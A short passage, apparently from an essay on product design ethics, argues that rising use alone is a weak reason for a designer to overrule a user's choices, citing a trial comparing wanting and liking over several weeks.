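A designer has more reason to overrule a user's clicks when the system helped create the taste behind them, because the clicks then partly reflect the designer's earlier decisions. But people acquire many tastes through exposure and are glad of them. In the companion trial, wanting and liking rose together for 45 per cent of participants, about twice the share whose wanting rose while liking fell. Growing use alone is therefore a poor reason to overrule someone. A designer has a better reason if the user enjoys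 the product less while wanting it more, but the designer can learn this only by measuring both over several weeks.
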